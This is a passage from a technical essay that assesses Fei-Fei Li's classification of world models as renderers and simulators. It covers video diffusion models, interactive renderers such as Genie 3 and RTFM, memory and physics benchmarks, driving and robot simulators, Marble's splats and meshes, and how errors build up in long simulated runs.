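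Li has a good reply to the main objection. A classification by use does not have to specify a design. "Ambulance" and "bus" are useful categories even though either vehicle could have a diesel or an electric engine. The categories help a dispatcher, though a mechanic needs to know the engine type. Li calls her taxonomy functional and says that it describes most of what companies are shipping. A film studio and a robotics laboratory want different outputs, and either could use her list without knowing how a system works inside. The Shanghai team more or less concedes this. Its paper's introduction calls the omission of design a fundamental limitation, but a later section describes the two schemes as complementary.

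In *VisualPatchWorld*, a paper on world models written as computer code, Xiong (2026) adopts Li's three roles and agrees that simulation is central, but treats the roles as jobs that one useful model should help with rather than as kinds of system. But Xiong compares existing methods by how they represent the world, which is the Shanghai team's second axis, and contrasts hand-built physics engines with networks that encode the world in continuous vectors.

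The reply is weaker for systems that do several jobs. When one model can return frames, states or actions on request, "renderer" describes the request rather than the model. *Physical AI* accepts this and recasts the functions as queries to a single internal state: what a sensor would pick up, what is present, what an action would lead to, and whether it would achieve the goal. It also lists what each kind of output fails to establish. Realistic video, for example, does not prove that a model would respond correctly if someone intervened in the scene, and a policy's actions do not show that it can be queried separately about their effects. If Li is right that the three types will merge, every system on her list will eventually need a separate test for each kind of query.

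## Renderers: what a video model knows about the space it shows

In the World Labs version of her essay, Li writes that a renderer carries "no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure", and that renderers' outputs "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". The first claim is about what the network contains, and the second is about what people can safely do with its output. Li does not claim that a video model holds no information about 3D structure at all, although that claim would suit the "painted skin" headline.

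Any of these could be true without the others. A network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, might contain depth information that is good enough for a film but far too unreliable for a robot. How likely this is depends on what a video model has to learn to produce convincing frames.

### From noise to a finished clip

Most text-to-video systems start by making the problem smaller. An encoder network compresses a clip into a much smaller block of numbers, called a latent, and a matching decoder turns latents back into frames. The diffusion model itself works on latents. One training step goes like this:

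1. The encoder turns a captioned clip into a latent, x₀.
2. The training program picks a noise level t, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two: xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε. At low noise levels αₜ is close to 1 and the clip shows through. At the highest level there is almost nothing but noise.
3. The network receives xₜ, the noise level and the caption, and outputs its estimate of the noise, ε̂.
4. The program computes the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖² and adjusts the network to make it smaller.

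Subtracting the estimated noise leaves an estimate of the clip. To make a new video, the system starts from a latent of pure noise and cleans it up, often in a few dozen steps. The decoder then turns the result into frames. The latent covers the whole clip, so the network works on the first and last frames together, which helps a roof keep its shape and colour throughout.

A toy example with a single number shows how a scene takes form. Suppose +1 means that a cup's handle points left, −1 means that it points right, and both are equally common in the training footage. Suppose also that the noisy value is 0.5. When nearly everything is still noise (α = 0.1, σ ≈ 0.995), the probability that the handle points left is 53 per cent. Once most of the noise has gone (α = 0.8, σ = 0.6), the same value gives a probability of 90 per cent. The layout is undecided at the start and settles as the noise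 falls. No cup exists before sampling begins, so the network has no stored handle position to retrieve, and a second run might well put the handle on the other side.

The squared error in step 4 has no term for distance or shape, so building a 3D scene internally would lower a network's error only if the scene helped it predict the noise.

A video model's training objective sometimes favours learning a scene's 3D structure but never requires it. In footage of a camera circling a tower, a network that had worked out the tower's shape could predict each new view. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues more generally that ordinary internet video contains implicit information about the rigidity of solid objects, the way one thing hides another, and the persistence of things out of sight. But a network can also lower its error by learning how façades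 usually slide past one another in drone footage. And if the training clips last a few seconds and the camera never turns back, forgetting whatever has left the frame doesn't increase the error.

### A frame for every key press

A model that works on a whole clip at once has no place for a user, since it has already drafted the last frame before anyone could react to the first. Interactive models therefore generate frames in order. If fₙ is the nth frame, aₙ the user's input at that moment and c the prompt, the model samples from

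p(fₙ | f₁, …, fₙ₋₁, a₁, …, aₙ, c)

and then adds fₙ to the history for the next frame. Video companies can convert an existing generator to work this way. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a model built on the company's Gen-4.5 video generator that produces one frame at a time and responds to camera positions, robot commands or audio.

Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system and Li's main example of an interactive renderer, runs at 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, explain why this is harder than making a film clip. If a user returns to a place after a minute, the network has to search a growing history for the relevant part several times a second. Small inaccuracies also accumulate, because each frame becomes input for later ones. Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory reaches back about one minute. Parker-Holder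 and Fruchter call this consistency "emergent", meaning that it came from training rather than from a scene model that engineers built.

World Labs' own renderer handles memory differently. *RTFM* (2025) describes a network that takes one or more photographs of a place and draws it from new viewpoints. The network learned from video to predict the next frame from earlier ones. The system labels every frame with a pose, the position and direction of the camera. When a user moves, the system looks up stored frames with nearby poses and gives the network only those.

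World Labs estimates that a naive design for an hour of 4K video would have to attend to well over 100 million tokens. RTFM needs much less computing power. It runs on a single H100 graphics processor and can keep a place in memory indefinitely. Its scenes do not change by themselves, but World Labs listed moving worlds as future work.

### No stored scene, by choice

Li is right that the two interactive systems she names, Genie 3 and RTFM, do not build an explicit 3D representation. Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast Genie 3 with methods that depend on one, such as Gaussian splatting, and World Labs says that RTFM does not build one.

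But this is a design decision, not a consequence of producing pictures. *InSpatio-WorldFM* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source model that also draws frames in real time, but keeps its views consistent with "explicit 3D anchors" as well as an implicit memory. Its output makes it a renderer, yet it does what Li says renderers don't do. RTFM is itself a partial exception. It doesn't record where walls are, but it does record where the camera was for every frame, and these poses assume that the world is a three-dimensional space.

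World Labs' account of RTFM also shows why Li's statement that renderers lack explicit structure needs the word "explicit". The network turns input frames into stored activations that, in the company's words, "implicitly represent the world", and reads from them to draw the next view. Li's company had therefore already published its view that renderers have implicit structure when she wrote her essay in June.

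### Depth without a depth map

Researchers can look for implicit structure with a probe, a small, simple model trained to predict a property such as depth from a network's activations. If a very simple probe succeeds, the activations contained the information in an accessible form.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether Stable Diffusion, which generates still images, represents depth internally. The model was trained without depth labels, yet a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the model's activations, could recover how near or far each part of the scene was. This worked even early in the denoising, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. Because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, they also altered the activations that carried the depth signal, and the layout of the finished picture changed to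 match. Depth is more useful for generating video than still images, since near things shift across the frame faster than far ones when a camera moves.

In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what a video model can do with such information. They gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, with no extra training for the task, and judged the resulting video. The tasks ranged from finding the edges of objects to showing how to use a tool. In a test with five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 produced a correct route within ten attempts in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2.

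These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that video models only copy surfaces, although a maze drawn on a flat picture is not a 3D scene. The scoring rule also matters, because allowing ten attempts suits an illustrator who can discard nine of them better than a robot that has to act on the first.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has provided a third kind of evidence. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3 that outputs lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distances with a laser, so its readings form a cloud of points in 3D. Waymo describes the extra training as transferring Genie's knowledge from 2D video into 3D lidar output, which would be easier if Genie 3 already held a good deal of information about depth. But Waymo also has a huge stock of real lidar recordings to train on, and its announcement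 doesn't show how much of the depth information came from them.

The evidence as a whole counts against the claim that these networks have no implicit 3D structure. It is harder to say how accurate that structure is and how long it lasts.

### Physics in familiar and unfamiliar cases

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video diffusion models on simple computer-made clips of balls moving and colliding, so that the researchers could calculate the correct continuation exactly. The models were close to perfect when speeds and sizes fell within the training range. Outside that range, errors grew sharply, and larger models trained on more clips did not solve the problem. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a physical law, and colour influenced the match more than speed did.

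Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the same diagnosis in more general terms in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 works. They write that world models of this sort sample from the patterns in their training footage and do not solve for how a physical system evolves. The typical failures they list include objects that appear or vanish without cause, shapes that drift over a long run, implausible collisions, and the same action having different visible results at different times.

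In a partially observable Markov decision process, the same action can have different results, since the transition function gives only probabilities. If a push knocks a cup off the table nine times in ten, a video model that reproduced those odds would be a good simulator in this respect. But the model's odds come from its training footage, where cups may fall more often than they do in kitchens because people upload clips in which something happens.

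Benchmark results on real events are less settled. Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical events twice each for *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), gave video models the opening of each event, and compared the models' continuations with what really happened. They set 100 as the score for agreement between two real recordings of the same event. The best of the eight models scored below 30, and models whose videos looked more realistic did not score higher. Within months Sand AI, a Chinese start-up, reported a score of 56 for its MAGI-1 model when the model was given a stretch of video to continue.

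These scores date from early 2025, so they are too old to describe the models of late 2026. Their rapid rise suggests that Li's "ceiling" on the physical accuracy of renderers is not fixed. But the finding that video can look good while its physics is poor supports her main complaint, because a company that selects its models for visual appeal may not notice the problem.

### Looking away and looking back

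*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video models account for changes that continue off camera, the way a pot keeps boiling after someone leaves the kitchen. Each of its 360 reference clips, some rendered in a game engine and some filmed, shows an object undergoing a change, such as powder pouring out of a container. The camera turns away while the process continues, then turns back. A model receives the first frame and a description, plus the camera's path or a series of actions if it can use them, and has to generate the whole sequence.

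The main measure is the Object Reappearance Score. A separate program searches for the object in every frame after the camera returns and outputs a confidence value for each. Frames in which it finds nothing count as zero, and the score is the average of all the values. The best of the ten models, Tencent's HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.582. TMTPost's October article on Li correctly reported the figure as 0.58 out of 1 and concluded that all ten models had failed.

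The score depends partly on how certain the search program is, so it does not mean that 58 per cent of objects survived. Even a flawless video would score below 1 if the program were less than certain. The measure is also lenient, because the program only has to recognise the object. A container of powder that came back as full as before would still count as found.

Models can also score well by barely moving the camera, so that the object never leaves the picture. This is largely why LTX-Video had the third-highest score, 0.330. Chen and colleagues also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each video, to judge matters such as physical plausibility that the automated measures often miss. Keeping the camera still probably inflated these scores as well. LTX-Video passed 57.0 per cent of the questions about memory, the highest share of any model and just ahead of HunyuanWorldPlay's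 55.6. MemoBench supports Li's view of renderers in general, but it does not directly test her examples, Genie 3 and RTFM, which were not among the ten models.

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tests separately whether models remember a scene and whether they let it change. It ran nine models through 200 cases in which things should stay the same and 60 in which something should happen out of view. HunyuanWorldPlay again came first, leading on all seven measures of keeping people, objects and places unchanged, but it started only 31.7 per cent of the events it was supposed to show. When the camera left and returned several times, the models' memory got worse with each visit.

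One explanation is that static scenes are the easiest to reproduce consistently. Zhou and colleagues note that two earlier benchmarks also found that the models best at spatial consistency tended to keep their scenes static. One of the two, *MBench* (2026), reports that current systems still have difficulty simulating changes that happen outside the frame. Those changes matter most for the robot and its cup. If the cup starts to roll while the camera points elsewhere, a model that returns it to its old position has reproduced the earlier scene accurately but shows the cup in the wrong place.

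### Driving through the city

Li's most vivid evidence is the drone shot over a city whose buildings "fall apart" when someone tries to drive between them. Nobody can literally run this test on a text-to-video clip, because the clip ends and the viewer can't steer it. Someone would first have to give a frame to an interactive model or rebuild the city in 3D from the footage.

A model makes a mistake if it contradicts what the drone saw, for instance by moving a tower to another street. The drone never saw the back of most buildings, so the model can invent a doorway there without being wrong.

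*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In one version, a model starts from a single image and generates an entire walk that ends with another look at the opening scene. The camera either returns to its original view or looks at the same things from a new position, as a driver in Li's city would. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compares the first and last frames and gives scores from 0 to 1, one for whether they show the same place and another for whether the layout, depth and perspective agree.

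| Model | Same place, old view | Same place, new view | Geometry, old view | Geometry, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.947 | 0.770 | 0.820 | 0.520 |
| HunyuanWorldPlay | 0.907 | 0.717 | 0.680 | 0.383 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.857 | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.367 |
| Happy Oyster | 0.833 | 0.637 | 0.517 | 0.343 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.683 | 0.243 | 0.533 | 0.130 |

All five models in the table did worse from a new position, and four of them kept the identity of the place much better than its geometry. Genie 3 had the highest scores of the eight models tested, but its geometry score fell from 0.820 to 0.520. Si and colleagues also show two Genie 3 failures in which the final frame shows a visibly different scene.

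This is roughly what one would expect from a network that represents space implicitly and imprecisely. A network with no representation of space would have little information to use from a new position, while the change of position should hardly affect one that had stored the scene accurately.

The scores are less reliable than their three decimal places imply. Each model had only 30 attempts at new views, the judge comes from the same company as Genie 3, and human raters agreed with the judge less on some of the new-view tasks. A model may also score low because it took a wrong turn, rather than because it failed to retain the scene.

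To separate the two, Si and colleagues gave six open models the same recording of a scene and had them generate only the last short turn. New views were still harder on average. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best geometry of the six from new positions in this test, but it scored only 0.130 in the table, where it had generated the whole walk itself. A model can apparently have useful spatial information and still lose it during a long session.

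"Fall apart" is therefore too strong for the best interactive renderer in this test and about right for the weaker ones, though no architect could work from any of them. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Google's newer system on 27 October, promising advanced physics and natural human motion. Three days later, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can still drift.

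### Cars and robots that practise in generated video

Several companies have started to work out whether a renderer can help train a robot, which is partly an engineering question. Self-driving companies came first because they have the most data and the most to gain from simulating accidents they cannot stage.

The Waymo World Model generates what a car's cameras and lidar would pick up in a tornado, on a flooded street, or facing an elephant. Waymo's engineers can change the car's driving, for example to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can also rearrange the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, or describe a different time of day or weather in words. The model can also continue from a recorded event or a dashcam video, so that at least the beginning of the simulation is based on something that happened.

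The Waymo World Model fits awkwardly into Li's classes. She defines a renderer's output as observations "in the form of pixels meant for human eyes", which combines the type of output with its intended audience. Camera images and lidar readings are observations, so the model produces the same type of output as a renderer, but for a driving program. TMTPost's October article put Waymo's and Wayve's models among the simulators and Genie 3 somewhere between the two classes. If Li accepted that classification, her claim about training robots would stand, but only because any renderer that proved useful to a machine would no longer count as a renderer.

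Outsiders can't easily judge how far to trust the Waymo World Model. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with its announcement, though it may well have run such checks privately.

A useful check would have to be closed-loop, meaning that each action the driving program takes updates the simulation and determines what the sensors show next. In an open-loop test, the program reacts to a fixed recording that its choices can't change. NVIDIA explains closed-loop testing in its account of OmniDreams, a generated driving world where it has run its own driving model, Alpamayo 1, in closed loop.

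*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that closely matching one recorded trip is no substitute for closed-loop results, since several futures may be safe and only one of them took place. It also asks developers to report rare events separately, because good scores on ordinary city driving are weak evidence of how a model handles dangerous cases. But companies want generated video most for events they have hardly any footage of, so they have little to check it against. For example, nobody can tell from the pictures alone whether a generated elephant moves as a real one would when a car brakes in front of it.

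Wayve, a British self-driving company, has built its GAIA models mainly for evaluation. EVMagz, a trade site, reported that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, and that Wayve designed it to generate safety-critical "what-if" scenarios and test driving systems across different vehicles. GAIA-4 followed in August 2026. According to TMTPost's October article, which its contributor labelled as AI-generated, GAIA-4 runs in a closed loop, so the road ahead changes in response to the driving program's decisions.

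Evaluation is in one respect more demanding than training, because a flawed test can let a dangerous driving system pass, whereas flaws in training material may show up later when engineers test the result. In their survey of the field, Zidan and colleagues still list as an open question how much photorealistic generation improves a car's planning, as opposed to merely supplying extra training data.

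The most direct challenge to Li comes from Ctrl-World, a video model that Guo, Shi and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They trained it on about 95,000 recorded runs of a robot arm, each with the commands the arm had received. Given a new series of commands, Ctrl-World generates video of what several cameras would see, and the video stays coherent for more than 20 seconds. The team let an existing robot policy act inside the generated video, then trained the policy further on successful runs. Its success rate with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent.

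Ctrl-World outputs frames, so by Li's criterion it is a renderer, and it did help train a robot. The team built it from recordings of real robots with the matching commands, which ordinary internet video lacks. They kept only the successful runs and measured what the policy could do afterwards. They also kept the runs short. That matters because, as TMTPost reports, the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua warned in July that errors in a world model's predictions grow with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long would accumulate four times the error.

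Some developers avoid part of the problem by giving the renderer less to do. With NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer, a conventional simulation engine handles the physics and geometry, and the generative model only makes the result look realistic and varied. Li could fairly cite this as support, since the part that has to be accurate comes from a simulator.

Li's sentence is true of a renderer that has been trained only on internet video and whose output nobody checks. Ctrl-World has made it out of date as a general statement about robots. Robotics teams can tolerate flawed practice material because they can run the retrained robot on a real table and count how often it succeeds. Li's other example, designing a building, has no comparable test. An architect needs the width of a doorway to be right in the drawing, and a renderer doesn't produce a drawing that can be measured.

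## Simulators: what they must get right and how near learned ones come

In the World Labs version of her essay, Li defines a simulator as a system that outputs "a geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful representation of the world". The simulator's "contract", which she sets out in the next sentence, is stricter because it requires all three: sound geometry, physics that obeys Newton's laws, and dynamics that follow from those laws. A system that delivers only accurate shapes, as World Labs' own Marble roughly does, meets the definition but not the contract.

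For the cup on the table, geometry means its shape, size and position. Physics covers properties such as its mass and its friction with the table, along with the laws that connect them to forces. Dynamics is how the cup moves under those forces. A program should be able to request the cup's speed as a number instead of estimating it from a picture.

### One step of a physics engine

A conventional simulator uses a hand-written physics engine, which divides time into short steps and runs the same routine at each one. Suppose each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a robot pushes a 0.3-kilogram cup across a table with a force of 2 newtons.

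1. **Forces.** With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the table resists with 0.4 × 0.3 × 9.8 ≈ 1.18 newtons. That leaves 0.82 newtons to speed up the cup.
2. **Integration.** Dividing the force by the mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared. A cup that started at rest now moves at 2.7 centimetres per second, and the engine shifts it forward by about 0.27 millimetres.
3. **Collision detection.** The engine checks whether the cup touches or overlaps anything else, such as a plate.
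4. **Contact resolution.** If it does, the engine calculates the forces that keep the two from passing through each other. The cup may push the plate into a glass, so the engine often has to repeat the calculation.

Engines arrange these stages differently. MuJoCo, which many robotics researchers use, solves the contacts while computing the acceleration, then moves everything forward. The video-game engine described in CryEngine's *In Depth Simulation Description* groups objects that affect one another into "islands", solves the contacts for each island, and repeats this until every object in the island has finished the step.

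After any step, a program can read off the cup's speed or the force between cup and plate. An engineer who reruns the simulation from the same state with the same inputs can get the same result. The weakness is that someone had to supply the 0.4. Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* (2026) explains that people must model shapes, contacts, friction and deformation by hand to simulate a new task, and that the simulator often still differs too much from reality for robots to use what they learned in it.

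### One step of a learned simulator

A learned simulator replaces the written laws with a network. Developers train it on recordings of scenes before and after an action until it predicts the later scene well. It then takes a description of a scene and an action and returns a description of the next scene. Friction affects the prediction, but usually not as a number that anyone can look up or change. To simulate a waxed table, the user of a physics engine lowers the friction value from 0.4 to 0.1, while the user of a learned model needs recordings of slippery tables.

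In exchange, the network can learn from real cables and cloth, whose properties are hard to measure, and nobody has to build each scene by hand.

Some research systems combine the two approaches. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, one module in OrbiSim calculates each object's position, velocity and forces, and a diffusion model only draws the result. PIN-WM estimates masses and friction coefficients from camera images. Both keep state that a program can read. Like physics engines, they cover only phenomena for which someone has written the equations.

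### Splats, meshes and where Marble belongs

Marble is hard to classify because it produces two descriptions of the same scene. One is a set of Gaussian splats, about two million of them in the full-resolution files that World Labs offers. Each of these blobs has a position, a size, an orientation, a colour and an opacity, and it fades smoothly from the centre outwards. To colour one pixel, the software follows a line of sight into the scene and mixes the blobs it meets, nearest first:

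C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the ith blob and αᵢ is the share of light it blocks at that pixel. If a white blob blocks 60 per cent and a brown one behind it blocks half of what is left, the pixel is 60 per cent white, 20 per cent brown and 20 per cent whatever lies further back.

This works well for pictures, but the formula doesn't mark where a cup's surface begins. In an NVIDIA tutorial, the user imports a Marble kitchen into Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and drops in a test cube. The cube rests on a floor the user added by hand but, with no surface to hit, passes straight through the splats. It collides with the kitchen only after the user imports Marble's other description, the collision mesh.

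A mesh represents surfaces as flat triangles joined at their edges. Marble's collision mesh has 100,000 to 200,000 triangles, and World Labs describes it as coarse and suited to simple physics. An engine can use the mesh to detect collisions by testing whether a corner of the cube has crossed one of the triangles.

The mesh supplies only shape. A stoneware cup and a steel cup can have identical meshes, but 100 cubic centimetres of stoneware weigh roughly 240 grams and the same volume of steel about 780. The mesh also lacks friction, which depends on both surfaces in contact, and speeds, because it captures a single moment. In NVIDIA's kitchen, one mesh covers the entire scene, so a cup on the counter would be part of the same fixed surface, and a robot could bump into it but not pick it up.

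World Labs' *Interactive world examples* includes a tavern in which visitors can fire projectiles, but a separate physics engine called Rapier handles the physics.

Li's essay calls Marble "our first move into this territory", meaning simulation. A month later, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief with Li among its nine authors, classified Marble as a renderer, along with Tencent's HY-World 2.0. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes Marble as a bridge between renderers and simulators.

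These verdicts conflict partly because they rest on conflicting definitions of a simulator. In the brief, a simulator must model geometry, physics, material properties and dynamics, and show the effect of changes. Marble models only geometry. According to the brief, systems built on explicit 3D geometry still fail to capture how a world changes. Li's definition joins its requirements with "or", so a faithful mesh is enough to meet it.

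The most useful test is Li's own, which asks whether a system can work out what happens when something pushes the cup. Marble can't, because it generates only the starting point for a simulation and needs Rapier or Isaac Sim to form a simulator. "First move" is therefore a fair description, while "simulator" claims too much for Marble alone. It is still more than a "renderer", since it produces surfaces that an engine can use, which a plain video generator does not.

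Li writes that Marble is dissolving the boundary between renderer and simulator because a single model produces both splats and meshes. But World Labs' help page *Mesh export* describes the splats as Marble's highest-fidelity representation and the meshes as derived from the generated world, with some errors to be expected. Marble is still mainly a system for making worlds to look at, with meshes that approximate their physical shape.

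### What researchers work on, and what their models expose

Wang and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing offer a broader view of how close learned models come to conventional simulators. They took eight capabilities of conventional simulators and recorded which ones each of the 200 papers they reviewed made a main contribution to. A paper could count towards several.

| Capability | What a conventional simulator provides | Share of papers |
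|---|---|---|
| Asset construction | Objects that users can edit or replace one by one | 19.0% |
| Physics engine | Solvers that enforce physical laws | 17.0% |
| Interaction | Agents can act on any part of the scene at any moment | 40.0% |
| Controllability | Users set positions and other values exactly | 62.5% |
| Stability | The same inputs lead to the same outcome | 40.0% |
| State feedback | Programs can read positions, depth, collisions and labels | 22.5% |
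| Diversity | Users vary scenes by changing parameters | 23.0% |
| Evaluation metrics | Correct answers are available for scoring | 25.5% |

As Wang and colleagues point out, the shares measure how much attention each topic gets, not how much progress researchers have made on it. Yet they mistakenly label the three most popular topics as relative strengths. For example, they count stability as a strength because 80 papers address it, but they also call drift the number-one engineering obstacle to practical use. Researchers may well write so many papers about stability because they haven't solved it.

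The survey's audit of interfaces is better evidence because it records whether a system has a feature. It covers the 163 papers that built something, of which 87 describe a closed loop. The position or motion of the camera, vehicle or robot itself is available in 65, and 45 provide sensor data such as depth. Only 20 provide a reward or a signal that the task is over.

Only six, under 4 per cent, let a program query the state of other named objects, or physical parameters such as mass and friction, while the model runs. They include OrbiSim, PIN-WM and two traffic models, TrafficBots and VectorWorld.

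Li's simulators output state, so the audit suggests that very few learned world models do the job she considers most important. But Wang and colleagues left out systems that companies had announced only in blog posts or technical reports, such as Genie 3. They also didn't count abstract vectors that only another network can interpret. Such vectors can be useful. According to the survey, Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC plans a robot's action in about 16 seconds by predicting them, compared with about four minutes for a method that generates pixels. The six systems represent state in a form that an engineer or a conventional program can use. Some of the other 157 may represent much of the state in a form that neither can use.

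Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that learned models can stand in for a simulator under restricted conditions but don't meet the strict definition of one. Their strict definition requires physics that someone can verify, no drift, statistically reproducible results, and support for closed-loop tests. A learned model may use random numbers and still qualify if users can control the randomness, but few of the papers report whether users can.

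### Missing data and wrong friction

Li lists four open problems for simulators, starting with the scarcity of 3D data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports that programs that generate 3D objects are improving quickly, but most of the objects are ready only for rendering. The objects often lack a correct scale, a material, a mass, a friction value or working joints, so a generated cupboard may look perfect but have doors that don't open. The Shanghai team describes the data supply as a pyramid. Passive video forms the base, simulation-ready objects and recorded interactions are in the middle, and measurements of touch and force, the scarcest data, are at the top.

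In the Stanford brief, Zhang and colleagues instead call action-labelled recordings, such as robot trajectories, the scarcest input. Which shortage matters more depends on the job. A system like Marble, which builds scenes, needs more objects with physical labels, while a model that predicts the effect of a push needs more recorded pushes.

A small error in one number can create a sim-to-real gap. A cup sliding at speed v travels a distance of v²/(2μg) before stopping, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At one metre per second, a simulator with μ = 0.4 predicts 12.8 centimetres. If the real value is 0.3, the cup slides 17 centimetres. A robot that learned in the simulator to release the cup 15 centimetres from the edge of a table will make it fall off.

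Engineers have several remedies. With domain randomisation, they train the robot under many different friction values so that it learns to cope with all of them, but this may make it too cautious, pushing too gently on most tables. With system identification, they estimate the real values from measurements and correct the simulator. They can also let the model keep adjusting after the robot has started work.

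Another response is to learn the simulator from real recordings. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite the sim-to-real gap as a reason to train robots inside such a model, as the Ctrl-World team also did. Learning the simulator removes the need to guess a friction coefficient, but the gap can return because the model may be wrong about a table that wasn't in its recordings.

### Geometry that looks right

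Li's third problem, wrong scale and surfaces that cross, is specific to generated worlds.

NVIDIA's kitchen had the first fault. Its cabinets and stove were about half their proper size until the user compared them with a one-metre cube and doubled everything. At half scale, a 90-centimetre counter is 45 centimetres high, so a cup falls from it in 0.30 seconds instead of 0.43, and a cup of the right material has an eighth of its proper mass. An architect could measure a doorway in the mesh, but would need a known length to work out its real size. According to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Releases Marble Update*, Marble's exports are now roughly the right size by default. That is good enough for driving a robot around a kitchen, though probably not for plugging in a cable.

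Overlapping surfaces can do more damage. Many engines push overlapping objects apart with a force that grows with the depth of the overlap, like a compressed spring. Suppose the stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre and the base of the 0.3-kilogram cup starts one centimetre inside the table, which hardly anyone would notice in a picture. The engine then pushes the cup upwards with 100 newtons, more than thirty times its weight, and it shoots off the table.

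World Labs says Marble's high-quality meshes, the detailed kind meant for display, can also have holes, uneven surfaces and stray "floater" surfaces. These faults appear mostly around thin or complicated structures, transparent or reflective materials, and areas that the input images didn't cover well. A wine glass is thin, transparent and reflective, so if an engine used such a mesh for contact, a gripper could pass through a hole in the glass or stop at an obstacle that isn't there.

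Users can fix some of this by hand. World Labs' *Collider Builder* is a browser tool for drawing boxes, spheres and cylinders inside a splat scene to serve as collision shapes. This adds back some of the manual work that generated scenes should save, but NVIDIA says its whole workflow takes hours, compared with the weeks often needed to model such an environment from scratch.

### Coffee, cloth and computing time

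Li ends her list with the computation needed to simulate rigid objects, soft objects, fluids and cloth together, which she says is orders of magnitude more than for one kind alone. She gives no figures, but the claim is plausible on a rough count.

A simulator needs 12 numbers to describe a rigid cup's motion: three for its position, three for its orientation, and six for how fast those are changing. Two hundred millilitres of coffee divides into 200,000 one-millimetre cubes. Each has a pressure and a velocity in three directions, so describing the coffee takes 800,000 numbers. Halving the width of the cubes multiplies that by eight and usually requires shorter time steps. The coffee and the cup also push on each other, so the two calculations have to agree at every step.

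Stiff materials are also hard to simulate because they vibrate quickly, so a long time step can make the simulation unstable. MuJoCo has an optional integrator that stays stable with stiff elements, but users who choose it lose other properties, including equations that also work backwards in time, which some optimisation methods need.

Learned models have the advantage that a video generator does about as much computing for a frame of spilling coffee as for a frame of a brick. But its user can't query it for how much coffee is left in the cup, and nothing guarantees that the amount on the table matches the amount missing from the cup.

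### How small errors add up

Li's list leaves out the accumulation of errors from step to step, which affects every simulator and learned ones in particular.

Suppose a robot follows the same policy in the real world and in a model of it, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Let ε be the most that the model can be wrong in one step. The usual measure is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event. If ε is 0.001, an event with a real probability of 70 per cent has a probability of between 69.9 and 70.1 per cent in the model. The effect on the total reward follows in a few lines:

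1. Mathematicians can pair a real run with a simulated one so that, as long as the two agree, they separate at the next step with probability at most ε. The probability that they have separated by step t is then at most tε.
2. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward at step t differs by at most tε.
3. Over H steps, the differences add up to at most ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2.

For 100 steps the bound is about 5 out of a possible 100, which most developers could accept. For 1,000 steps, or about 42 seconds at Genie 3's 24 frames a second, it is about 500 out of 1,000, so a policy that scores 500 in the model could score anything from 0 to 1,000 in reality. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, the growth Zhou Zhihua warned about in July.

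This is a worst case, in which errors never cancel out. In some physical situations, small differences have little effect. Two cups that start to slide at slightly different speeds, for example, come to rest in nearly the same place. But if a cup is teetering on the edge of the table, a difference of a millimetre determines whether it falls. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that such sudden changes, which are common when objects touch, make long runs especially fragile.

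The bound is too optimistic in assuming that ε holds everywhere, because developers can measure the error only in situations for which they have data. A program that searches for high-scoring actions may find ones outside those situations that the model wrongly rates as excellent. For instance, a robot could learn to "pick up" a cup by exploiting a hole in the cup's mesh.

Developers try to limit drift by keeping simulated runs short or restarting them often from real observations. Several teams also train a model on its own imperfect output so that it learns to recover from mistakes. Wang and colleagues found no worst-case limit on drift in any of the papers they reviewed. Claims about stability are also hard to compare because each team defines it differently.

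The same arithmetic applies to a physics engine with the wrong friction coefficient, but an engineer who sees the cup slide too far can find and correct the coefficient.

### Rebuilding real tasks in simulation

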